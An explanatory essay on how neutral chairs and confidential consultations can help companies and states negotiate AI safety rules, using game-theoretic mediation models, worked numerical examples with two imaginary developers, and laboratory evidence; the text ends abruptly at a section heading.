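# Neutral chairs and private consultations in negotiations over AI safety

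## Why parties to a negotiation bring in a neutral chair

A chair is the person or state that runs a negotiation, setting the agenda, calling on speakers and often writing the draft that the parties end up signing. A neutral chair has no stake in the outcome, unlike a rotating chair, who is one of the parties and holds the post in turn, as European Union governments do with the six-month Presidency. Tallberg's *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union* describes some form of chairmanship as a standard feature of political decision-making at every level. In negotiations over AI safety rules, the chair can help most by asking each party in confidence what it could accept, then proposing terms that no party would have dared to put forward itself.

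### A deal that neither side can see

Two imaginary AI developers, Alder and Birch, are negotiating a common rule that would require each to give new models to outside testers for a safety review lasting a fixed number of days before release. Alder has a model nearly ready and loses sales every week it waits. It would still accept up to 75 days, because it expects a harsher law if the industry agrees on nothing. Birch is some months behind and wants a long review. It thinks testers would find very little in under 45 days, and it would rather have no rule than an ineffective one. Both would therefore accept 60 days, but Alder says it can accept 30 at most, and Birch says it will sign nothing under 90.

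Each side has a reason to hide its limit. If Alder admitted it would agree to as many as 75 days, Birch would hold out for 75, and if Birch admitted it would accept as few as 45, Alder would offer only 45.

Alder's 75 days and Birch's 45 are their walk-away points, the worst terms that each would still prefer to no agreement. Rowe calls this the "reservation point" in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching sheet, and defines it as the point past which a party's best alternative is better than continuing to negotiate. It depends little on temperament. If the statute that Alder fears died in committee, its 75 might fall to 20 overnight. The zone of agreement, the set of terms that every party prefers to no agreement, runs from 45 to 75 days here.

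```
Days of review        0     15    30    45    60    75    90    105
Alder claims          [===========]
Alder would accept    [=============================]
Birch would accept                      [=========================>
Birch claims                                              [=======>
Zone of agreement                       [###########]
```

The true ranges overlap by 30 days, but the claimed ranges are 60 days apart. If Alder understates its limit by *s* days and Birch overstates its own by *t*, the overlap they can see is the true overlap minus (*s* + *t*), here 30 − (45 + 45) = −60. Had each shaded its limit by only ten days, the claims would have been 65 and 55, and they would still have found a deal. The wider the true overlap, the more both sides can bluff and still see that a deal is possible. Real bargainers also make concessions after their opening demands, so a bluff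 need not end in failure. But each would rather the other conceded first, and some talks run out of time before anyone has conceded enough.

The Program on Negotiation at Harvard gives the example of a salary negotiation. A candidate who would accept $70,000 to $80,000 and an employer willing to pay $65,000 to $75,000 can settle between $70,000 and $75,000. That range depends only on the candidate's minimum and the employer's maximum, which careful negotiators keep private.

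The zone can also be empty. Rowe notes that the distance between reservation points may be negative, in which case nobody settles unless a reservation point changes. *Barriers to Agreement*, a chapter in a business handbook, distinguishes talks that a party should leave because it has a better alternative from talks that fail even though a zone exists. The two cases look the same to the other side. Alder and Birch would make exactly the same public statements if their real limits were 30 and 90. Tallberg calls avoidable deadlock "negotiation failure", in which the parties can't identify the zone because their own tactics hide it.

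### The negotiator's dilemma

In a negotiation over a single issue, an honest party loses ground to a dishonest one, but the total they have to share stays the same. Once there is a second issue, concealment leaves both worse off.

Suppose Alder and Birch must also decide who sees the testers' reports of serious faults. Alder wants the reports to go only to a regulator, and Birch wants them published. On length, Alder now wants 45 days and Birch wants 75. Each company has ten points to divide between the two issues according to how much it cares about each. Alder puts 8 on length and 2 on confidentiality, while Birch puts 2 on length and 8 on publication. Meeting halfway on both issues would give each company 5 points, while a trade in which Alder gets its 45 days and Birch gets full publication would give each 8.

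To find that trade, at least one party has to say which issue matters more to it. Suppose Alder does and Birch does not. Birch can then pretend that length also matters a great deal to it, get everything it wants on publication, and concede only half the days in return. Birch scores 8 + 1 = 9 and Alder scores 4. Alder can do the same to Birch if only Birch says which issue matters more. The table lists Alder's score first.

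| | Birch is open | Birch conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is open** | 8, 8 | 4, 9 |
| **Alder conceals** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

Alder gains a point by concealing, whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. Both therefore conceal and finish with 5 points each, when they could have had 8 each by being open. David Lax and James Sebenius, two scholars of negotiation, named this the negotiator's dilemma. Openness helps the parties create joint gains, but it also exposes an open party to a counterpart who is trying to claim those gains. *Negotiation Analysis* (Sebenius, 1992) treats managing that tension as one of the field's main concerns.

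The scores above are invented, and the dilemma is not always so strict. A later textbook, also called *Negotiation Analysis*, starts from an ideal of "full, open, truthful exchange" and claims that people making deals, as opposed to settling disputes, often come close to it. It then turns to a middle course in which negotiators tell the truth but don't reveal their bottom lines. That would protect Alder's 75, but it would not have helped Alder in the table, where Birch exploited Alder's priorities.

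*The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* presents a theoretical model of the risk negotiators take when they reveal their preferences. It predicts that experienced negotiators will outperform naive ones at competitive tasks, especially when they know the other side's preferences and the incentives are high. It does not predict this advantage for tasks that are mostly about finding joint gains. Talks between rival AI developers, or rival states, involve professional negotiators and high stakes for money or security, so they seem likely to be closer to the competitive kind, in which candour is risky.

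### What a confidential third party changes

Alder and Birch could ask an outsider for help, and what the outsider may do depends on the role. A convener brings the parties together and may or may not take part in the bargaining that follows. A mediator may propose terms but cannot impose them, whereas an arbitrator's decision binds everyone who accepted the procedure. The kind of chair described here mediates and also runs the meetings.

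Most of the thinking about these roles comes from lawsuits. *Alternative Dispute Resolution* (Mnookin, 1998), an encyclopedia entry by a Harvard law professor, describes mediation and arbitration as the main ways to settle a legal dispute without a court. They differ on private meetings, which matters for the confidential chair. A judge or arbitrator who met one side alone would ordinarily be acting improperly, but Mnookin observes that many mediators do so routinely, often promising not to pass on what they hear. These meetings are tolerable because a mediator can't impose an outcome. Alder can tell a mediator that it would accept 75 days, knowing that she has no power to award 75, but it would be foolish to tell an arbitrator, who does have that power.

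Alder tells the chair on Monday that its limit is 75, Birch says on Tuesday that its limit is 45, and on Wednesday the chair proposes 60. Neither company has learned the other's limit. Each can infer something from the proposal, and Alder can now guess that Birch's limit is 60 or lower, but they have learned much less than if they had told each other their limits.

The proposal is also easier to accept because it comes from the chair. If Birch had suggested 60 days, Alder would have wondered what Birch knew. Negotiators tend to undervalue an offer simply because an adversary made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. The American Arbitration Association's *Best Practice for Mediators* notes that a party may reject a settlement proposed by its opponent that would look reasonable coming from a neutral.

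Mnookin (1993), in *Why Negotiations Fail*, counts reactive devaluation as one of four barriers to agreement that a neutral may help to overcome, along with strategic behaviour, errors of judgement, and conflicts between a party and its own agents. The last of these could arise at Alder, where a policy chief who told the press that 30 days was the limit has staked her own reputation on that number, even if the board would accept another. It is easier for her to concede to a text from the chair than to one from Birch.

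A mediator can also help one side convey a fact without making it common knowledge, which Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff argue, as reported in Mnookin's 1998 entry, is something parties sometimes want. Alder might be willing to let Birch suspect that Alder could accept 60 days. But once Alder has said so openly, and both know that both know it, Birch can treat 60 as the starting point and bargain upwards. A mediator can pass on the hint without Alder having to acknowledge it. She can also make the hint less precise, or tell both sides to end the talks if their limits do not overlap. Jennifer Brown and Ayres worked out these last two devices in formal models.

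### What it leaves unchanged

Alder can lie to the chair too. If it reports a limit of 55 days instead of 75, a chair who splits the difference will propose 50 days instead of 60, and Alder will gain ten days by lying. If both companies repeat their public bluffs in private, the chair sees the same gap as everyone else. In *Managing a conflict*, Balzer (2021) states that disputants in general may be reluctant to reveal what they know, so the procedure itself has to give them an incentive to share it. A promise of confidentiality protects a party from its rival but gives it no reason to be honest with the chair.

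If no deal would leave every party better off than its alternative, a chair who cannot change those alternatives cannot produce an agreement. The chair also cannot ensure that the parties keep a deal once they make one. Parties who settle a lawsuit through mediation can enforce the settlement as a contract, but usually no court can enforce a declaration between states. When a party would gain by breaking the deal later, economists call this a commitment problem, and finding terms that all parties accept now does not solve it.

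The number of parties also matters. *Strategic Barriers to Dispute Resolution* (Mnookin, 2003) compares two-party and multiparty negotiations and warns that requiring unanimity invites holdouts. If ten developers must all sign, the last can demand concessions in return for signing, even when the chair knows every developer's true limit.

Mnookin (1998) acknowledges that listing ways mediators might help does not prove that they help often enough to justify forcing mediation on people. Mnookin also cites the economist Steven Shavell, who asked why two rational disputants would not sort out their differing expectations by themselves. Mnookin replies that people are not always rational, and that strategic behaviour can block the exchange of information they need. This is plausible, but the reply does not rest on measurement. Most people with a legal problem do manage without a third party. Barendrecht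 (2026), in *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, reports that few respondents in surveys of legal needs name mediation or arbitration as the process that resolved their problem. Direct negotiation is by far the most common route.

### Who negotiates over AI safety, and what they hide

States negotiate over treaties, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, and over non-binding declarations, such as the one governments issued at Bletchley Park in 2023. Legislators negotiate over statutes, as when the European Parliament and the member governments had to agree on a single text for the European Union's AI Act. Companies negotiate with officials, and sometimes with each other, over codes of practice and voluntary pacts. A developer may be involved in all of these negotiations in the same year, and what it admits in one can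 affect its position in another.

The table lists what such parties have reason to hide. It is based more on the logic of bargaining than on records, because a party that hides something well leaves little record of it.

| What a party hides | Who typically holds it | What an admission could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of its systems | Developers; states with their own programmes | Looking weak loses leverage; looking strong attracts rules |
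| Incident record | Developers; agencies that use AI | Lawsuits, investigations, tougher terms |
| Cost of delay | Developers close to a release; states whose firms lead | Others learn how much it would concede to avoid waiting |
| Security weaknesses | Developers; states | Attackers learn where to look; rivals demand safeguards that it cannot yet meet |
| Domestic mandate | Governments; legislators answering to a party or coalition | Others push to the edge of what its parliament or voters would accept |

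Parties may lie by exaggerating or by understating. A government will usually exaggerate how tightly its parliament has bound it, because a negotiator who cannot make concessions is hard to pressure. A developer might understate the capability of a model that sits just above the threshold for a burdensome duty, or overstate the same model's capability to show that the company can do without a deal.

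These secrets also differ in whom they affect. Alder's losses from a 60-day delay are a private cost because they affect nobody else. Capability is closer to what bargaining theorists would treat as hidden strength, because if the talks collapse and the two sides race, Alder's true capability changes what Birch ends up with. Security weaknesses can also affect others, since a stolen model may reach a third party outside the agreement. The formal models of mediation handle private costs and hidden strength separately, and a chair has to know which of them is blocking a deal.

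### The order of the work

Much of the chair's work comes before the parties meet. Folberg's *Essentials of Mediation* describes how the neutral in a legal mediation often talks first with each side's lawyers about who will attend and what has made direct talks difficult. In negotiations over AI rules, someone, usually the convener, first judges whether concealment is the obstacle and whether a chair could help. The parties then choose a chair and agree on a mandate, including what the chair may repeat and to whom. The chair next meets each party alone, in confidential consultations that diplomats call confessionals, and uses what they say to write a compromise text that belongs to no party. Under the single-text procedure, the parties criticise that draft instead of exchanging their own, and the chair revises it, often going back to individual parties between versions. When the objections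 have shrunk enough, the chair closes the talks by signature, by vote, or by a silence procedure, under which the text counts as accepted unless someone objects before a deadline.

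## When a party will tell a mediator the truth

If a chair proposes the midpoint between the limits that Alder and Birch report to her, both have a reason to lie. To get honest answers, she needs a procedure in which no party gains by misreporting to her. This is the truth-telling condition, which economists call incentive compatibility. She can only choose what to propose after each combination of reports, including proposing nothing. Whether that is enough to meet the condition depends on what the parties are hiding.

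There are too many possible ways of running a negotiation to compare them all, and the revelation principle, which the economist Roger Myerson developed in its most general form, makes this unnecessary. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain it with a thought experiment. Take any bargaining game in which each player has settled on its best strategy. A mediator could ask each player in confidence for its true position, work out what that player would have done in the game, and carry out the result. No player could gain by lying to her, because it could then also have gained by playing the original game differently, and it was already using its best strategy. So a mediator who receives honest confidential reports can reproduce any outcome that the players could have reached in some other way. To find the best achievable result, it is enough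 to compare procedures in which being honest is each player's best strategy.

### A model of hidden strength

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, used this principle to ask what a mediator with no power, money or information of her own can do for two sides on the brink of war. The sides compete for a pie of size 1, and the model has four steps.

1. Each side learns in private whether it is strong, which happens with probability *q*, or weak.
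2. Each side reports "strong" or "weak" to the mediator in confidence, and may lie.
3. The mediator proposes a division of the pie or quits. Both sides know in advance what rule she follows.
4. Each side accepts or refuses. Unless both accept a proposal, they fight, and the pie shrinks from 1 to θ.

Two sides of equal strength that fight each get θ/2, half of what is left after the fight. A strong side that fights a weak one expects a share *p* of what is left. In talks over AI rules, strength could be a lead in capability, and the fight could be a race with no agreed rules.

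Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, chose a simple case for a laboratory test of the model. They set θ at 0.7 and *q* at 1/2, and a strong side beats a weak one outright (*p* = 1). If Alder and Birch are the two sides, a fight gives Alder these amounts:

| | Birch is weak | Birch is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder is strong** | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| **Alder is weak** | 0.35 | 0 |

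An equal split would suit both sides on average, but a strong Alder refuses it. Alder doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak, so it expects (0.70 + 0.35)/2 = 0.525 from a fight, which is more than the 0.5 it would get from the split. If the two sides exchange no information, the best offer is 0.7 to one side, chosen in advance, and 0.3 to the other. The side offered 0.3 accepts only if it is weak, so they avoid a fight half the time.

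The best rule for a mediator does much better:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong side and 0.3 for the weak one with probability 5/8; otherwise an equal split |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split with probability 1/2; otherwise quits |

### Where the 5/8 and the 1/2 come from

A mixed pair gets the unequal split with probability *u*, and two self-declared strong sides get an equal one with probability *e*. The mediator wants *e* as high as possible because, under this rule, the sides fight only when both are strong and she quits. Two conditions limit how high she can set it.

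The truth-telling condition is that a weak side must do at least as well by admitting weakness as by claiming strength. The left side below is its expected payoff from the truth, and the right side its payoff from the lie:

```
(1−q)·½ + q·[u(1−θ) + (1−u)·½]  ≥  (1−q)·[uθ + (1−u)·½] + q·e·½
```

The acceptance condition is that a strong side offered half must prefer half to a fight. It can't see whether its opponent is weak or strong, but it can work out the probability *w* that the opponent is weak, given that the mediator has proposed an equal split:

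```
½  ≥  w·θ + (1−w)·θ/2,    where  w = (1−q)(1−u) / [(1−q)(1−u) + q·e]
```

With θ = 0.7 and *q* = 1/2, these reduce to two short inequalities:

```
Truth-telling:   0.2u + 0.25e   ≤  0.25
Acceptance:      0.2(1 − u)     ≤  0.15e
```

The largest *e* that satisfies both conditions is 1/2, and it requires *u* = 5/8. Two strong sides meet a quarter of the time and the mediator quits in half of those cases, so the probability of peace is 1 − 1/8 = 7/8.

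A weak Alder can check whether lying would pay:

| | Alder admits weakness | Alder claims strength |
|---|---|---|
| Birch is weak | 0.5 | 5/8 × 0.7 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.625 |
| Birch is strong | 5/8 × 0.3 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.25 |
| **Average** | **0.4375** | **0.4375** |

Lying gains a weak Alder 0.125 when Birch is weak and loses it the same amount when Birch is strong, because the mediator may then quit and leave Alder to fight a strong opponent. Alder is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the model assumes that an indifferent party tells the truth. A strong Alder also gains nothing by pretending to be weak. Its best plan after that lie is to refuse the mediator's proposal and fight, which yields 0.525, the same as honesty.

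### What the mediator adds to direct talks

Suppose Alder and Birch announce their strength to each other instead. A strong Alder that hears Birch admit weakness will never accept half, because it knows it could get 0.7 by fighting. Every mixed pair must therefore settle at 0.7 and 0.3, which means *u* = 1. The truth-telling inequality then limits *e* to at most 0.2. Two strong sides now settle only one time in five, and the probability of peace falls to 1 − 1/4 × 4/5 = 0.80. I calculated this number for the worked case, but it matches the general formula that Hörner and colleagues derive for the best direct talks in which both sides are honest. They also prove that equilibria in which the parties sometimes lie can't match the mediator in this case.

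The mediator's advantage comes from keeping a strong side unsure whether its opponent is strong or weak. When she proposes an equal split to a strong Alder, the chance that Birch is weak is 3/7, so Alder's expected payoff from fighting is 3/7 × 0.70 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5. That equals its share of the split, so Alder may as well accept. With the occasional equal split, a weak side loses less by being honest and gains less by claiming strength, so the mediator needs to punish claims of strength less often. Casella and colleagues, following Myerson, call this "obfuscation". It depends on confidentiality, since in open session each side would hear the other's report.

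Her other device is her readiness to quit. Quitting looks foolish when she has to do it, because two strong sides have just told her the truth and each would accept half rather than the 0.35 it expects from a fight. But if she always proposed the equal split in such cases, a weak Alder could claim to be strong and earn 0.5625 on average instead of 0.4375. Weak sides would lie, and she would learn nothing from the reports. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting is no more effective than direct talks. Casella and colleagues think the commitment is realistic for professional mediators, who have a reputation to protect. It is harder to imagine a chair making that commitment when the chair's own government has publicly promised a declaration within days.

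### Why the power to impose terms adds nothing

An arbitrator in the same dispute could impose 0.625 and 0.375 on every mixed pair. A strong Alder would resent the award, which would reveal that Birch is weak, but would have to accept it. The mediator can't make Alder accept 0.625 when it knows it could get 0.7 by fighting. Instead, she proposes 0.7 for Alder five times in eight and 0.5 the other three times, which averages 0.625. Both sides expect the same payoffs as under arbitration, so they have the same reasons to be honest, and the probability of peace is again 7/8. Hörner and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds throughout their model.

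The arbitrator must also be willing to end the process without a settlement. If she always imposed a peaceful one, strong and weak sides would care only about the size of their share, and a weak side could copy whatever report got a strong side more. Both would then expect half on average. A strong side wants at least 0.525, so it would never agree to arbitration.

"Enforcement" here means only the power to impose a settlement on parties who have agreed to arbitration. The model assumes that parties will keep to a settlement once they accept it, so it does not cover a developer that signs a rule on testing and quietly skips the tests the next year. The result therefore does not show that an AI agreement can do without inspectors or penalties.

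### When the advantage disappears

The mediator's advantage in this example depends on how common strong sides are.

| Share of strong sides (*q*) | Peace, best direct talks | Peace, best mediation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| 3/5 | 1 | 1 |

When the probability *q* that a side is strong is 3/5, a strong side is likely enough to face another strong side that it accepts an equal split without further information. When *q* is 1/3, a strong side offered half would think its opponent was probably weak and would fight, so obfuscation fails and the mediator can achieve no more than the parties could alone. With θ at 0.7, she improves on direct talks only when *q* is between 0.4 and about 0.57. Oddly, peace is less likely when fewer sides are strong, because a weak side that lies has more weak opponents to take advantage of, and the mediator must quit more often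 to deter lying.

Outside this band she can still help if a fight would be very destructive (in the version where strong always beats weak, if it would destroy more than a third of the pie). The main risk is then that a strong side will claim to be weak, learn in direct talks that its opponent is weak too, and attack. Hörner and colleagues show that a mediator can discourage this by sometimes proposing an unequal split even to two weak sides, so that a party that has claimed to be weak can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. A developer hiding a breakthrough might face the same temptation.

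The best rule is also fragile. *Popular information*, a background text on the Nobel Prize website, notes that one procedure can have several equilibria, some much worse than the one its designer intended. Casella and colleagues point out more specifically that a strong side offered half is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If even a few weak sides lie, it is slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent when offered an equal split, so it does better to refuse. If nearly all weak sides stayed honest but every strong side refused the equal split, the probability of peace in the worked case would fall from 0.875 to about 0.56.

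A mediator could leave some margin for error by aiming for a slightly lower probability of peace. If she proposed the unequal split to mixed pairs with probability 0.70 instead of 0.625, and settled two strong sides with probability 0.42 instead of 0.5, a weak side would strictly prefer honesty and a strong side would strictly prefer to accept. The probability of peace would be 0.855, still higher than in direct talks. Strong sides would still accept as long as no more than one weak side in eight lied. These figures follow from the two inequalities above and do not appear in either paper. The margin is still thin, and in the laboratory test many more than one in eight weak players claimed to be strong.

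### When the secret is a private cost

The result changes if the parties are hiding what a fight would cost them. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) begins with an example in which one country makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand of another. The first country would win a war with probability 0.4, at a cost of 0.1. The second would win with probability 0.6, and its cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, but only the second country knows which.

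A demand for half the prize is safe, because even a low-cost opponent expects only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war. A demand for 0.9 leaves the opponent 0.1, which it accepts only if its cost is high. The first country's expected payoff from the larger demand is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 it gets from the safe one, so it takes the risk, and half the time there is a war.

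A mediator can't find out for the first country which kind of opponent it faces, because a high-cost country will lie to any mediator who would use its answer. If it admits that its cost is high and she passes this on, it ends up with 0.1, whereas it gets 0.5 by pretending that its cost is low. It could safely tell the truth to a mediator who kept the answer to herself, but then the first country would know no more than before and would still demand 0.9.

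Fey and Ramsay generalise this into a theorem. When the parties are uncertain only about each other's costs, they can reach exactly the same outcomes with a mediator as by talking directly. The theorem covers neutral and biased mediators, any number of rounds, and private and public messages. It assumes that either party can reject the final settlement and fight, that the mediator can't change the rules or payoffs, and that she learns only what the parties tell her. In the example, a mediator who learned the second country's costs independently could prevent war altogether.

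Their proof shows how two parties can replace a mediator who uses chance in her proposals. Each announces its cost and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33, and the result decides which outcome they carry out. Neither can bias the result as long as the other picks its number at random.

The parties can be this open because one side's cost of fighting doesn't affect what the other would get from a fight. If Alder is strong and learns that Birch is weak, it will turn down half the pie because it now expects to win. If Alder learns only that a fight would be costly for Birch, its walk-away point stays the same. It may want to ask for more, but it has no new reason to refuse a deal it would already have accepted. In the proof, Alder doesn't ask for more because both sides are expected to reject any settlement reached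 by departing from the plan. Real negotiators might not carry out that threat. The theorem is about which outcomes are possible, and a mediator might still help the parties settle on a good one.

The two teams studied different secrets, and each acknowledges the difference, so their papers don't contradict each other. Fey and Ramsay also find, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, that hidden strength is the harder obstacle to peace, while uncertainty about costs may be relatively benign. A mediator's skill with information is therefore most useful when strength is hidden, which is where the parties have the most difficulty on their own.

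### How much any procedure can achieve

Even with private costs, a chair can design a procedure that makes honesty pay, but only by giving up some deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this for a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself and is unsure what it is worth to the other. If their possible values overlap, so that neither can be certain a trade would benefit both, no procedure can meet all of the following requirements:

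- each party does best by being honest;
- each expects to gain from taking part, or at least not to lose;
- no outsider adds money;
- they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

In their standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best procedure allows a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It blocks 7 in 16 of the trades that would benefit both sides. These are the trades with the smallest gains, so the procedure still secures 27/32, or 84%, of the total possible gain (a percentage calculated from the paper's threshold). For the blocked trades to go ahead too, an outsider would have to pay a subsidy equal, on average, to the total possible gain.

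The dispute over the length of the safety review has the same structure. Birch has a minimum and is the seller, Alder has a maximum and is the buyer, and the number of days is the price. If either limit could be anywhere from 0 to 100 days, the chair's best rule is to propose a length only when Alder's reported maximum exceeds Birch's reported minimum by at least 25 days. To get that length, she adds the two limits, adds 50, and divides by three. If Alder honestly reports a maximum of 75 days and Birch honestly reports a minimum of 45, she proposes about 57 days.

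If Alder reports 55 instead, the apparent overlap is only 10 days and the deal is lost. Alder doesn't know Birch's limit when it decides whether to lie, so it has to consider its average gain over all the limits Birch might have, where the gain is the distance between the agreed length and Alder's true maximum. That average is 12.5 days if Alder is honest and 10.5 if it reports 55. If the chair simply split the difference and Birch were honest, the same lie would raise Alder's average from about 14 days to nearly 19. The chair gets the truth by being willing to turn down a deal even when she can see an overlap of 20 days. As before, this works only if the parties believe her when she says she will walk away.

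The chair isn't essential, though. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a game in which buyer and seller submit sealed offers at the same moment and trade at the average if the offers are compatible. Each side shades its offer in its own favour, but Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this example the game does as well as any procedure could. Alder, with a limit of 75, would offer about 58 days, Birch would ask for 55, and they would settle at about 57, just as they would with the chair. An intermediary with her own interests could make matters worse. For example, a broker who maximised her own profit would block every trade in which the gap between the two sides' limits was less than 1/2.

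The impossibility result holds only if the parties' limits are spread over a range. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade and gives neither party a reason to lie. Limits in real negotiations may cluster similarly, perhaps at 30, 60 and 90 days, and a chair might then do well with a standard figure. But Myerson and Satterthwaite note that any probability of values in between, however small, restores the impossibility.

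It also applies to a single object. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, studied two parties and two assets, and found that full efficiency is possible in two cases. In the first, each party owns one asset and the two are worth more together than apart, so whoever completes the pair will pay more than the other needs to receive. In the second, one party owns both assets and they are substitutes, so the owner may be willing to sell one. Full efficiency is impossible in the two opposite cases. If Alder had a large archive of incident data and Birch had the tools to analyse it, a deal over both might therefore be easier than a deal over either. However, the parties in this model can pay each other, which governments and developers negotiating safety rules seldom do.

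### Sorting the secrets in an AI negotiation

None of these papers deals with AI, so applying them to AI negotiations is an inference. For each of Alder's secrets, a chair can ask whether learning it would change what Birch expects to happen to Birch if the talks fail. If it would, the secret is hidden strength. If it would only show Birch how badly Alder wants a deal, the secret is a private cost.

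| Secret | Likely kind | What follows for the chair |
|---|---|---|
| A lead in capability | Hidden strength | Confidential reports and careful proposals may achieve more than direct talks |
| Cost of delay | Private cost | Sealed simultaneous offers may work as well as a mediator |
| Limits set by a parliament or board | Private cost | The same; evidence from outside the talks would help more than another private meeting |
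| Security weaknesses | Hidden strength if a rival or thief could exploit them | The holder has strong reasons to keep silent, and a leak would do lasting harm |
| Incident record | Mixed | A private cost where the danger is lawsuits; closer to hidden strength where it reveals what a system can do to others |

The answers depend on what happens if the talks fail. A lead in capability is hidden strength if the alternative to an agreement is a race. If the alternative is a statute that would bind both companies equally, Alder's lead may hardly affect Birch, and the chair can treat it as a private cost. Cost of delay can also change category, because a developer that can't wait might cut corners in a race, which would hurt its rivals.

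Even for hidden strength, the mediator in the model of Hörner and colleagues has an advantage only under certain conditions. She must be able to quit, and the parties must have a rough idea of how common strong sides are but no simple way to check each other's strength. Developers publish some test results and governments run their own evaluations, so part of what a company would like to hide about its capability is already known, which limits what obfuscation can achieve.

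### More than two parties

All the results so far concern two sides, and most negotiations over AI rules have many more. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* surveys work showing that trade in a market approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. But in a market, a buyer whose limit is too low for one seller can try another, whereas a common rule must suit everyone who signs it.

If Alder's maximum and Birch's minimum are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the same scale, the minimum will be below the maximum half the time. With five developers like Alder and five like Birch, a single number of days suits all ten only if every minimum is below every maximum, which has a 1 in 252 chance. The true odds must be better, because developers face the same technology and many of the same laws, so their limits are not independent. Still, a chair who needs unanimity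 may get honest answers from all ten developers and find that no rule suits them all.

Honesty is also harder to secure with many parties than with two. If each of ten parties tells the truth with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Parties might also coordinate in ways that the two-party models can't represent. Two of them might agree on a story before they see the chair, or compare notes afterwards and work out what a third must have told her.

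They also don't say what quitting means when some parties could go ahead without the rest. In the two-party case, refusal leads to a fight. If nine developers can sign without the tenth, the tenth's walk-away point is what it can expect when its rivals have an agreement and it is outside it. That may be worse for the tenth than no agreement at all if customers or governments come to demand the signatories' standard, or better if the nine slow down and the tenth does not.

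## What experiments and crisis records show about mediation

Casella and colleagues tried out the best rule for hidden strength on 144 people, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Pairs of players divided 100 points, with payoffs as in the worked example above. Half of the players were strong in six of the sessions, and a third in the other six. Each session had 12 participants, who changed partners every round and played under three procedures:

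- In direct talks, the players told each other that they were strong or weak, or stayed silent. Each then demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out.
- With a computer mediator, they sent the same messages in confidence to a program that applied the best rule, which stayed on a screen in the room throughout.
- With a human mediator, a third participant read the messages and chose what to propose.

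| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak players who admitted weakness** | | | |
| Half of players strong | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| A third strong | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| **Pairs that settled** | | | |
| Half of players strong | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| A third strong | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit weakness to the computer as to an opponent, while strong players were mostly honest under every procedure. Yet pairs settled no more often with the computer than in direct talks, and far less often than the 87.5% and 78% possible under the model. With human mediators, they settled about eight percentage points less often than in direct talks, a statistically significant difference.

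The comparison should have favoured the computer, because direct talks left it plenty of room to improve. The best direct talks in the model need a random draw that both sides can see, and the players had none. Without it, the most peaceful pattern of direct talks that Casella and colleagues worked out would settle 59% of pairs when half the players are strong and 44% when a third are. Players who talked directly settled at about those rates.

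### Where the deals were lost

In the sessions where half the players were strong, the computer would have quit on 12.5% of pairs if everyone had been honest. But many weak players claimed to be strong, so more pairs looked like two strong sides, and the averages in the paper imply that the computer quit on about 20%. In another quarter of pairs, it made a proposal that someone refused, usually a strong player who had been offered 50. Strong players who had reported honestly turned down more than a third of such offers.

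Strong players had a reason to refuse an equal split. Under the best rule, half the points and a fight are worth the same to a strong player only if nobody lies. At the levels of honesty in these sessions, a fight was worth about 51 points to a strong player offered 50, even if the opponent was certain to accept. The rule also has a less peaceful equilibrium, because even if everyone is honest, a strong player who expects the other strong players to refuse does best by refusing too.

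Strong players accepted almost 60% of these offers, which is more than the theory predicts once people lie. The most likely reason is that mistakes reduced their earnings only slightly. Given how the others played, 93% of strong players and 64% of weak ones earned within 5% of the most they could have. Together, these small errors still led to many fights. Only 5 of the 72 participants in these sessions were always honest and always accepted an equal split when strong.

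A different problem arose when a third of players were strong. The best rule then never offers half to an honest strong player, so it doesn't rely on obfuscation. But about three in ten strong players hid their strength and then refused the modest shares the computer proposed. They lost nothing by this, because a strong player gets 70 from a weak opponent whether they settle at 70 and 30 or fight. Casella and colleagues suggest that some may have preferred to start a fight themselves rather than have the computer do it for them.

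The human mediators had no training and no reputation to protect, and the players didn't know in advance what rule the mediators would follow. When half the players were strong, these mediators quit in 36% of the cases where both players claimed to be strong, while the computer quit in 50%. An experienced chair would probably do better. But a chair who has never worked with the parties could have the same problem, because they can't predict what she will do with their answers.

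The experiment comes from a 2020 working paper, and its participants earned $28 on average for 90 minutes of play against strangers. Developers and governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they have more to lose if they are caught lying. They also have much more to gain from a successful lie, so we can't infer from the experiment how honest they would be.

### When only one side has a secret

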